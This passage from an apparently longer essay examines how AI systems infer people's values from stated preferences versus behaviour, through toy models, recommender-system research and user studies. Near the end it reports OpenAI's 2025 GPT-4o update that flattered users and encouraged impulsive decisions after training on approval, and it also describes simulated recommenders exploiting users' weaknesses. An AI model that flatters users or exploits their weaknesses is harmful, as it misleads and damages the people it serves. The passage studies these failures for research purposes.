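Maya's words and dinners gave only two equations for three unknowns: how much more she values a phone-free dinner than one with her phone (*v*), the phone's pull (*b*), and what approval adds to her words (*s*). Suppose her assistant also asks her each morning whether to hold her notifications that evening. Nobody else will hear her answer, and the phone isn't tempting her yet, so the designers assume that her answers depend on *v* alone.

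On the Boltzmann assumption with β set to 1, the natural logarithm of the odds that she does something equals how much more strongly she is drawn to it than to the alternative. This gives three equations:

- In company she endorses the norm 19 times in 20, so *v* + *s* = ln(19/1), or about 2.94.
- Her twenty dinners put *v* − *b* at about −2.2, as before.
- In private she asks for her notifications to be held on a fraction *f* of mornings, so *v* = ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)).

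| Mornings on which she asks | *v* | *s* | *b* | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 percent | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | She wants phone-free dinners and gives in |
| 20 percent | −1.4 | 4.3 | 0.8 | She wants her phone and praises the norm for approval |

In both rows Maya says the same things around other people and picks up her phone equally often, but she has opposite values. The assistant should hold her notifications if the top row is right and let them through if the bottom row is right.

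If the private answers give *v* directly, *s* and *b* aren't needed for tonight's dinner, but both numbers are useful elsewhere. A pull of 3.2, for example, is too strong for a gentle reminder to overcome, because even if the reminder halved it, she would still pick up her phone on about two evenings in three.

The social reward helps the assistant interpret other things she says. Suppose she tells the same friends nine times in ten that children shouldn't have phones before they are thirteen, and the assistant has no private evidence about her view. If approval rewards this opinion as much as the other one, her real support for the rule is about 0.3 when *s* is 1.9 and −2.1 when *s* is 4.3.

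### Breaking the assumptions

The equation for the private choice is the most worrying, because Maya may like to sound like a good parent even to a machine. If pleasing the assistant is worth 2 to her, answering yes on 73 percent of mornings means *v* is −1.0, and her praise is mostly for show after all.

The phone may also tempt her at breakfast. If she feels a quarter of the dinner pull when she answers, the private equation becomes *v* − *b*/4 = 1.0. Solving this with the dinner equation gives *b* of about 4.3 and *v* of about 2.1, so she wants phone-free dinners twice as much as the simple model implied.

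It is harder to decide whether all of *b* is temptation. Suppose 1.5 of the 3.2 is a tired woman's reasonable wish for half an hour to herself, which she forgets in the morning. Her value for a phone-free dinner that evening is then −0.5, and the assistant should probably let her have the phone. Her answers and conduct are the same either way, so designers who treat all of *b* as a mistake are making a further normative assumption.

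The equations may also be about different things, since Maya's norm covers the whole family and the morning question covers only her own phone. If everyone else is going to scroll through dinner, she might refuse the offer on 80 percent of mornings and still wish all the phones were in a drawer.

Mistakes about how erratic she is matter less. If β is 0.5 in the mornings, *v* is 2.0 rather than the 1.0 the simple model gives, but any positive β gives *v* the same sign. The sizes of *s* and *b* are less reliable, because calculating them means comparing choices from settings where β might differ.

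Finally, a small sample leaves *v* very uncertain. Eleven yeses in fifteen mornings is 73 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 92 percent, so *v* could still be slightly negative.

### Longer sessions and less happy users

Few people will answer the same question every morning, and companies that recommend videos or posts rely mostly on what their users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to the host of a party where a guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes somebody will move it. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

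Their theory of the gap divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2". The user looks at one item after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- *m* is what an item is worth to system 2, on average, while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have got from doing something else in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
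- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average, system 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items. The user then looks at another *p*/(1 − *p*) items after system 2 has had enough, because system 1 keeps going. The expected length of a session is therefore

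1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and its expected value to system 2 is

(*m* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

System 2 decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does so only if this value isn't negative.

Suppose *W* is 1, *m* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so the user enjoys ten items per session and gains 0.5 from each. The company then makes its content more moreish but no better.

| Moreishness, *p* | Items per session | Value of a session to the user |
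|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0, because the user has quit |

If *p* is 0.9, a session would last 19 items and be worth −4, so the user stops opening the app. The longest sessions the company can get are 15 items, when *p* is five sixths, and those sessions are worth zero to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero.

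The company can't see the last column. If it had instead raised *q* from 0.9 to about 0.93, sessions would also have grown from 10 items to 14, but their value would have risen from 5 to 7. The company can't use session length alone to distinguish this improvement from the change that cut the value to 1.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since what grips them is often enjoyable too. Suppose that each rise in *p* also raises *m* by 0.4 times as much. A session's value then grows from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that until the user quits at about 0.9. A company that stopped at 0.5 would have helped its users by increasing engagement, but it couldn't identify that stopping point from its data on session length.

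The model's normative assumption is that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. This seems right for someone who meant to watch ten videos and watched nineteen, though it would give the wrong answer about Huckleberry Finn. The model also assumes that people can predict how a session will go, which the gym members who expected to make twice as many visits as they did give us reason to doubt. A user who thinks *p* is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 4 from opening the app, loses 4, and may well open it again the next day. Such users wouldn't quit when the model predicts, and the company would get no warning.

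### Whether people come back

If system 2 decides when to open an app, opening it is better evidence of value than staying on it. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal et al., 2024), cited in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), uses this idea to infer value from return visits. It does so with temporal point processes, which are statistical models of when events happen.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes one way that visits could depend on value. A person's rate of visits rises when the value she gets from the recommendations exceeds a natural rate of decay, and falls when it doesn't. If the recommendations are regularly too poor, the rate drops to zero and she leaves. A good service would attract ever more visits under this rule alone, which is unrealistic, so the model also includes a level of interest that runs down with long use.

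A learner with this kind of model would take into account the time between sessions as well as their length. Someone might watch fourteen videos every session, but return after one day, then after three, then after ten. She is probably getting less from the videos than the constant session length suggests.

Returning to an app or website is still behaviour, though, and a value learner needs a theory of why people do it. People open apps out of habit or because their phone buzzed. Many students who would have paid to remove TikTok from campus presumably opened it every day because being the only one without it was worse. People also stop visiting a useful service once it has met their need, as when they find a flat through a housing website.

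### Anchoring clicks to an explicit signal

Another approach is to find one action whose meaning is fairly clear and use it to interpret all the others. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) did this with three days of notification data from millions of Twitter users. Twitter let people press "See less often" on a notification, and the paper assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. The paper calls an action with a known meaning an anchor.

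To see how an anchor works, suppose people click on 1,000 notifications and then press "See less often" on 30 of them. Suppose also that they press the button on 10 percent of the notifications they click on but don't value. The 30 presses then imply that people didn't value 300 of the notifications, so they valued the other 700, or 70 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which is easy to get wrong. People tend to look at a notification before they dismiss it, so they press the button more often after a click. If a learner used a general rate of 5 percent instead, it would infer 600 unwanted notifications and conclude that people valued only 40 percent of what they clicked on.

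Milli and colleagues made much the same mistake in an early version of their model and found it because the results looked absurd. The model started with a 50 percent chance that a person valued the notification. The early version ignored the link between clicking and dismissing, and in it a click lowered this chance to 32 percent. Once they added the link, a click raised it to 65 percent, watching a video to 77 percent, and replying to 93 percent. The corrected model also learned that a long time spent on Twitter is better evidence if the notification brought the person there than if they were already using the app.

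The choice of anchor is a normative assumption, and other buttons would have been worse. Milli and colleagues point out that people pressed "Favorite" to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. Even "See less often" can mislead, since someone might press it on a reminder about an unpaid bill even though she would be sorry to miss the reminder.

The researchers also had to estimate how people treat notifications they don't value, so they assumed that people valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. This is a rough assumption, since some people must have valued some of the random ones. The researchers judged the model by whether its results made sense and didn't compare them with what users said they valued. The percentages therefore show only that the method can give plausible answers.

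### A common recipe for words and deeds

Maya's dinners, a press of "See less often" and a spoken instruction look like very different kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a single recipe for interpreting them. The learner treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and works out what each option would lead to. The probability that she chooses option *c* is then proportional to

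exp(β*r*(ψ(*c*))),

where ψ(*c*) is what the option leads to and *r* is her reward for that. If someone switches off a robot, for example, she could have done nothing. Switching it off leads to the robot stopping where it is, and doing nothing leads to it carrying on, so the robot can infer that she prefers it to stop.

The options a person chose from matter as much as her choice. If she tells a robot not to go into the water, it could obey by never moving. But she would probably have told it to stay still if she had wanted that, so the fact that she didn't is evidence that she wants it to do something.

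The recipe also shows where Maya's social reward comes from. When she tells her assistant to hold her notifications, she is choosing between different evenings. When she praises phone-free dinners to her mother-in-law, she is choosing mainly between a warmer and a cooler conversation, and dinner will probably be the same whatever she says. A learner that treated both remarks as choices between evenings would overestimate how much she values the norm.

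Jeon and colleagues combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind of evidence. This is valid if the pieces are independent once the person's values are known. The same mathematics can help a learner decide what to ask. Suppose the assistant considers the two rows of the table about Maya equally likely. Another month of dinners wouldn't help it choose between them, but a single yes to the private question would raise the probability that she wants phone-free dinners from 50 to nearly 80 percent.

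### When another source helps

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that two sources of evidence together leave less ambiguity about a person's reward function than either does alone, provided each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. They call such ambiguity complementary.

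Similar reasoning applies to Maya. Her dinners and her public remarks together rule out combinations of *v*, *b* and *s* that neither could rule out alone, but they still don't determine *v*, which is what the assistant needs to know.

Skalse and colleagues add that most of the sources they studied leave similar kinds of ambiguity when all the evidence comes from one environment, so they suggest collecting it from several. The assistant might learn more about Maya from ten dinners at her sister's house, where everyone's phone charges upstairs, than from a hundred at home.

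The theorem also assumes that the learner is right about how people produce the evidence, and researchers often make this assumption by leaving out the gap. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues use both comparisons and demonstrations to infer how much weight simulated agents give to different values. Their method is meant for agents whose behaviour is guided mainly by their values, and it is unclear whether Maya's is.

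### Why multiplying can go wrong

Suppose a learner has no theory of the gap and treats Maya's words and conduct as two slightly noisy measurements of *v*, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Her words give 2.94 and her conduct gives −2.2. Multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate of about 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

The learner is now more confident than it would be with either source alone, even though both sources are evidence against its conclusion. If *v* were 0.37, each measurement would be about five standard deviations off. A person who got two readings this far apart from a pair of thermometers would suspect that one was broken, but multiplying the probabilities only averages them.

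Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, illustrate this problem with Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may mention toast to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better and giving in. Inferring her preferences from her words and from her choices gives conflicting results, so at least one of the two methods is confidently wrong. The researchers want the learner to become less certain when this happens.

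Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, starts with two reward functions, which in this case come from Alice's words and Alice's conduct. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a random mixture, such as 30 percent words and 70 percent conduct.
2. Simulate a set of behaviour in which 30 percent of the examples pursue the reward function from her words and the rest pursue the one from her conduct.
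3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that would explain the whole set.

Each repetition produces one possible account of what Alice values, and together these accounts form a broad distribution that runs from toast to cake. But the distribution stays narrow where her words and actions agree. If both imply that a household robot should wash the dishes with soap, every account implies it too, and the robot doesn't need to ask.

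Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, by Alice's true values, acting on any reward function in this distribution is at least as good as acting on the worse of the two originals. They also show that no method of this kind can guarantee more. The guarantee is weak, because the worse of the two originals could be very bad.

The algorithm can also miss the truth if both sources are wrong. In the researchers' simulated kitchen, a robot can turn flour directly into pasta, or into dough that it can then make into cake or toast. It can't undo any of these steps. When the two sources disagree about cake and toast, a robot using the algorithm should make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop. But if Alice wants pasta, the robot can no longer make it, because it has already turned the flour into dough.

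A variant of the algorithm guards against this by letting each source be wrong about each food separately. It keeps pasta as a possibility, so the robot leaves the flour alone, but this makes the robot less useful if the choice really is between cake and toast. No version avoids this trade-off between being useful and allowing for more kinds of mistake. The researchers tested their methods only in this small kitchen, with five runs per method.

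### Confidently wrong theories

One objection is that a learner with a wrong theory may do more harm than one with no theory, because it can use the theory to explain away the evidence against it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a bad model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

More data can make this worse. Suppose Maya says yes on 73 mornings out of 100, and the assistant assumes that social reward doesn't affect her answers. It can then be fairly sure that *v* lies between about 0.5 and 1.4. But if pleasing the assistant is worth 2 to her, the true value is −1, which the assistant then considers almost impossible.

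This objection is right about untested theories, but a good theory of the gap makes predictions that could turn out false. If *v* is 1.0 and the rest is temptation, Maya should usually leave her phone alone when it is charging upstairs and the temptation is weak. If she climbs the stairs to fetch it most evenings, the theory is probably wrong. If she doesn't, that is weaker evidence for it, since someone who simply likes her phone might not bother with the stairs either.

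Trusting only words or only conduct doesn't avoid the problem either, since setting *s* or *b* to zero is also a theory of the gap, and usually a less plausible one. A sensible precaution is to compare the predictions of several theories. If they all fail, the learner can fall back on something like the broad distribution from words to conduct and treat the matter as unsettled. Testing can expose many of the factual mistakes that designers make along with the normative assumption, but it can't replace that assumption.

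### Knowing where someone is weak

A theory of the gap also creates a danger that simpler approaches partly avoid, because estimating *b* means learning what Maya finds hard to resist. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that offers a user one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Five features of each video, such as its genre, affect how much the user enjoys it. Another five, such as cliffhangers, keep the user watching without adding enjoyment. The user is more likely to finish a video that closely matches their tastes and weaknesses.

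A recommender that knew everything about its users and tried to make them finish the video succeeded about 77 percent of the time, but its users scored about −2.4 on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else. When another recommender chose the video each user would enjoy most, users finished only about 46 percent of the videos but scored about 3.

Recommenders that started with less information and were optimised for finished videos all did some harm. The one given only people's preferences did the least harm at first, but it gradually learned their weaknesses from what they watched and became more harmful. The one given only their weaknesses did the most harm at the start. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI system to learn values directly than to learn biases and then deduce values from behaviour.

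That is good advice where a direct route exists, such as Maya's private answers. But the harm attributed to knowledge in the simulation comes mostly from the recommender's goal. The systems that tried to get videos finished ended up harming users, whichever facts the systems started with. The simulation also assumes that cliffhangers are worth nothing to anyone, which many viewers would dispute.

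Many companies want people to keep watching, and they could still use an estimate of *b* against the person it describes. An advertiser who learned that Maya nearly always gives in at ten past seven would know when to send her a message. Her assistant should use what it knows about her weaknesses only for help she has agreed to, and keep it from anyone who gains when she gives in. Deleting the estimate would not be enough if the dinner records remained, because anyone who had them could calculate it again.

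### When to ask, and when to do something reversible

A learner that is still unsure about someone's values can often ask, but questions take up people's time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to find out how they wanted their walls painted before baking a cake. The learner should ask only about doubts that affect what it is about to do.

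One of their examples is an assistant that has to book a flight. Alice says she wants the shortest one, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. The options, with toy prices, are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. The one-hour flight fits what she says, and the nine-hour flight fits what she has usually chosen. If an hour matters as much as a dollar, the five-hour flight is best, and if it matters twice as much, the two-hour flight is. Any of the four could be right, so the assistant should ask before it books.

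If Maya can be relied on to answer correctly, her assistant should ask a question when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its harm is greater than the burden of answering. Suppose answering burdens Maya by 1 unit, and wrongly holding her notifications for an evening would harm her by 10. The assistant should then ask if it is more than 10 percent unsure. If she can release the notifications with one tap, the mistake might harm her by only 2, and asking would be worthwhile only above 50 percent doubt. The assistant's doubt about the likelier of two possibilities never exceeds 50 percent, so it should act and let her release the notifications if it is wrong. For a mistake that would do 1,000 units of harm, such as deleting an account with years of family photographs, even a 1 percent doubt is ample reason to ask.

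When nobody is available to answer, the learner can look for an action that keeps the alternatives open. For each reward function the person might have, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' robot estimates how much less it could achieve after an action than after doing nothing. The average loss is the action's penalty. Because the penalty applies to single actions rather than whole plans, a kitchen robot can start on lunch and stop only at the step that would use up the dough.

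Maya's assistant can hold her messages without deleting them, and let calls through if someone rings twice. It should ask her its question at breakfast, because at ten past seven the question would be one more notification.

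## What happened when systems followed words, deeds or both

Suppose a company tests two versions of Maya's assistant, one that follows her instructions and one that follows the record of her dinners, to see which serves her better. The second will probably do better if the company counts how many of her future pickups each version predicts, but the first may well do better if it asks her at breakfast how dinner went. Researchers who have made such comparisons with real people also had to choose a measure of success, and their choice often favoured one kind of evidence before they had collected any data.

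### Predicting the next choice

The most direct comparison comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). American adults made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a sure sum of money and a gamble on a larger one. With those choices still in view, they spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They had a reason to write good instructions, because their bonus could depend on what an agent chose for them. Later they made 13 more similar choices. The researchers gave the earlier choices to one agent and the written instructions to another, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and counted how many of the later choices each predicted.

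Past choices predicted later ones slightly better than instructions did. Across the 147 participants, the agent given past choices correctly predicted 75 percent of later choices and the agent given instructions predicted 71 percent, a difference of about half a choice in thirteen. Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

Most of that gap seems to come from people's difficulty in writing instructions. Claude also wrote a description of each person's preferences, from the same 13 choices the person could see. An agent given only this description scored 74 percent, about as well as the agent that had the choices. So a short text can hold the relevant information, but the participants' texts held less of it. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, predicted no better from descriptions it had written than from the participants' instructions, but it did better with Claude's descriptions.

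Some people's preferences are also harder to describe. Someone might take a sure $30 over an 80 percent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The standard economic theory of risk rules this out, since the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Few people would think to write "I like certainty, but I stop caring about small differences once both options are unlikely", even if that is how they choose. About a quarter of participants showed no reversals of this kind, and for them the two agents did equally well. For the rest, past choices were the better guide.

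Participants also chose which agent would act for them, and 59 percent picked the one based on their past choices. About 35 percent picked the agent that turned out to be worse. Those who picked the agent based on their instructions expected it to do 7.3 points better on average, but it did 4.1 points worse. An assistant therefore can't assume that its user knows which kind of evidence predicts her best. She might still have a good reason to want it to follow her instructions, such as not wanting to be held to her past, but only 12 percent of participants mentioned any reason other than getting the best result.

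Ellis and Huang also gave a third agent both sources, but it scored only 72 percent. The first two agents made the same prediction 75 percent of the time, and in those cases the third nearly always agreed. In the other 25 percent, exactly one of the two was right, because there were only two lotteries to choose from. Since the agent with past choices scored 4 points higher overall, it must have been right in about 58 percent of these conflicts, and the agent with instructions in about 42 percent. But the third agent followed the instructions in 66 percent of them. Its score is about what we would expect if it sided with the instructions two times in three regardless of whether they were right.

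When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4, it followed the instructions in only about 52 percent of the conflicts. Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude may stick more closely to what people tell it because Anthropic trains it on a written set of principles. They treat the comparison as exploratory, because participants knew that Claude would be acting for them and may have written with Claude in mind.

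Agents were scored on how well they matched people's later choices, so an instruction could help only by describing what its writer would do anyway. Suppose a participant was alarmed to see how often she had gambled, wrote "take fewer risks than I did", and then gambled as before. An agent that obeyed her would have scored worse. The task also involved no moral norm, and Ellis and Huang point out that it leaves out present bias and the wish to look good. Their results are good evidence about how well people can describe their tastes, but very little evidence about people who don't live by the standards they profess.

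A smaller study of email gives more reason to doubt people's descriptions of themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI system draft. People's choices were strongly related to the effort of writing the emails and unrelated to their urgency, yet on average people ranked urgency as the most important factor. They mentioned urgency in about 20 percent of the explanations they gave while choosing but in 66 percent of their reflections afterwards, so they may have been reporting a theory of when people need help rather than remembering what had influenced their choices.

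A rule that weighted the factors as people had ranked them predicted 57.7 percent of the choices. Giving every factor equal weight did slightly better, at 58.9 percent, and weights taken from people's behaviour reached 61.3 percent. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong, because people ranked urgency and effort almost level, at averages of 2.06 and 2.18 out of four. The best rule predicted 27 more of the 750 comparisons than the worst, and accuracy here, too, meant matching what people picked.

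### Fewer clicks and better reviews

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues let people judge the results for themselves. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and how much they would "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They used the answers to train models that predicted both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

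Then 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 articles, and each received a recommendation from the remaining ten. This was either the article one model predicted they would most want to read, the article the other model predicted they would ideally want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. All rows except the first and last show average ratings on a seven-point scale.

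| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The table has evidence for both sides, although the paper's title favours one. The first row can be used to support trusting conduct, and the third and fourth to support trusting people's considered judgement. The last two rows suggest that a company could lose some clicks and still keep its customers, but they are weak evidence of that because nobody had to pay anything or come back.

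The study compares what people say they are drawn to with what they say they would like to be drawn to, which is close to Alexander's distinction between urges and goals. It does not compare words with deeds, because the "actual" preferences were also self-reported. Only the decision to read the article resembles ordinary behaviour, and even there the alternative was to read one of the ten articles at random.

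Readers may also feel better off partly because an article looks worthy. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. A reader might feel better off after reading the finance tips but never act on them, and Khambatta and colleagues didn't check whether readers used the advice.

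Everyone had to read the recommended article, including people who had turned it down and would have skipped it on a real news site. As a rough calculation, suppose that a rating of 1, the bottom of the scale, means no benefit, and that people benefit only from articles they choose to read. Multiplying the share who chose to read by the average benefit gives 0.52 × 2.20, or about 1.14, for recommendations fitted to actual preferences, and 0.40 × 2.91, or about 1.16, for those fitted to ideal preferences. The advantage of fitting to ideal preferences almost disappears because fewer people choose those articles. This calculation applies everyone's average rating to those who chose to read, who may well have got more out of the articles than the others did. Still, an assistant that recommends only what people wish they wanted may benefit them less than their ratings suggest.

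### What Twitter's ranking amplified

On a social network, what one person reads also affects others, so the reader's satisfaction is a less complete measure. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all the tweets in random order.

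The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt somewhat worse about those opponents after reading them. Whom the reader followed shaped both sets of tweets, so that choice alone can't explain the difference.

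When asked about each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Only its political tweets scored lower, by 0.18. Engagement therefore seems to have been a passable guide to what users said they wanted from Twitter, except on political tweets, where it was poor.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each user said they most wanted to see out of about twenty they had judged. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed roughly the same.

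Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets must have tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, instead of at random, the timeline had much less such hostility and did not show people more tweets from their own side. A learner that follows someone's words can often consider other people where that person has no strong view.

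Nobody used either of these timelines. They also drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which had been chosen for engagement. Users may have rejected the other side's tweets because few of the available ones were civil.

Agan and colleagues found a different pattern on Facebook in *Automating Automaticity* (2023). As Milli and colleagues summarise it, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. One explanation is that many people would be ashamed to favour their own race but see nothing wrong with favouring their own party. If so, asking them what they want would correct the racial bias but not the political one, which they endorse.

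It is unclear what the Facebook study compared. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, describes what seems to be the same audit, which two of them worked on. In their description, an algorithm trained on what people looked at in their news feeds had more bias against other groups than one trained on whom they added as friends. Adding a friend is also behaviour, so if this description is right, the study would show that deliberate conduct is less biased than quick conduct, and little about people's words. A value learner could still use that result by giving more weight to choices that people had stopped to think about.

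A feed can also follow a standard chosen by its designers, rather than its users' clicks or wishes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five new rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) feeds with 9,386 Americans for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Some participants kept their normal feeds, and each of the others got one of the new rankings. All five were designed to favour material that might reduce hostility or inform people, such as posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.

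The new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That is small, but the gap has grown by an average of about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X. They reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on their well-being.

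These feeds were a slight failure judged by users' own reports, but a slight success judged by how Americans feel about each other. Most participants presumably never asked for a feed that would make them like the other party more, so a value learner that served only its user would have had no reason to build one.

### Helping people say what they want

Poor instructions limited the lottery agent's performance, so better ones might change the comparison. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed roughly half of them about what the feed was for and about cases they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of light-hearted humour. The rest received similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone.

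Of the people who were interviewed, 48 percent preferred the feed built from the interview and 29 percent preferred the one built from their first description. Those who revised their descriptions on their own were split almost evenly between their two feeds. Advice to be more specific apparently did little, while questions about particular posts helped people notice what they had left out. The interviewer had no record of their behaviour, so the improvement came from having people say more about what they wanted.

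Ratings of chatbot answers also suggest that specific requests are more useful than general ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed data from 1,396 people who had rated how important it was to them that AI systems be factual, creative, safe and so on, and then rated several models' answers to their own messages. People who cared more about one of these qualities favoured models that other participants had found strong in it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on a computer's measure of it.

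Someone may sincerely say she values informative answers and reward answers that people find informative. A program that looks for the wrong features in the text may still conclude that she doesn't mean what she says. Before a value learner classifies someone as inconsistent, it should check that its measure of "informative" resembles hers.

Requests about length were easier to connect with behaviour. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. The compatibility principle would predict this, since "shorter" describes the thing being rated much more closely than "helpful" does.

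When Chen and colleagues predicted which answers people would choose, no kind of information about an individual improved the predictions by more than 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is very little to learn from, but a new assistant often has no more than that. It may do better at first by assuming that its user is like other people than by drawing conclusions about her from a few remarks.

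General statements can also be accurate but incomplete. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of a personalised news service, 77 percent of 698 readers had listed the category they clicked on most among their interests. On average, that category received only 14 percent of the weight in their profiles. A reader who lists politics, science and sport may well read about all three, but her list won't show that she mostly reads about football.

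People's wishes for their feeds also change, and few people go back to a settings page. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension that prompts viewers about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. If a viewer watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, Compass suggests that she might want to avoid such clips. It also adds and removes videos itself. Because YouTube's algorithm learns from behaviour, Compass imitates a viewer who wants what she has asked for, so that the algorithm receives behaviour that matches her stated wishes.

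In a ten-day trial, 15 people used either Compass or a version that waited for them to take the initiative. Those with Compass adjusted their preferences 11.5 times on average. The others averaged 0.14 times, or a single adjustment in a group of about seven. Videos that people had said they wanted made up 49 percent of the Compass feeds and 20 percent of the other feeds.

The wanted videos took up 59 percent of Compass users' viewing time. This is more interesting than the system showing more of them, which it was built to do. If people had asked for documentaries to look good and then skipped them, that share should have been below 49 percent. So these viewers at least watched what they had asked for. The finding needs repeating, because the study had so few participants and they knew they were in a study.

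Asking people what they want still invites answers that make them look good. A study of young adults' news feeds, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), tried to avoid this by asking participants whose words and behaviour differed to design a feed for an invented person with stated values. That removes some of the pressure to look good, but people may fill someone else's feed with news, such as foreign affairs, that they would never want to read themselves.

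### Training a chatbot on approval

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that unintentionally made it lean too far towards what users reward. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In the account it published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its published guidelines.

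Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called that decision wrong. In effect, OpenAI had judged the update by users' approval, which was also one of the signals it had used to train the model.

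A thumbs-up falls somewhere between word and deed. It is a deliberate comment on an answer, unlike lingering on a tweet, but people usually give it with the answer still in front of them. Someone who sincerely asks for honest criticism of her business plan may still give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls it brilliant and not to one that points out its flaws. If OpenAI had asked her a month later, after the plan had failed, she might have judged the two answers differently.

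The episode is weaker evidence than a trial would be. OpenAI released several changes together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons. OpenAI, rather than its users, also set the standard the model broke. Many users would probably endorse that standard, and the complaints suggest that some did, but OpenAI's account doesn't compare what individual users said they wanted with what they approved.

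### Doing well by the other standard

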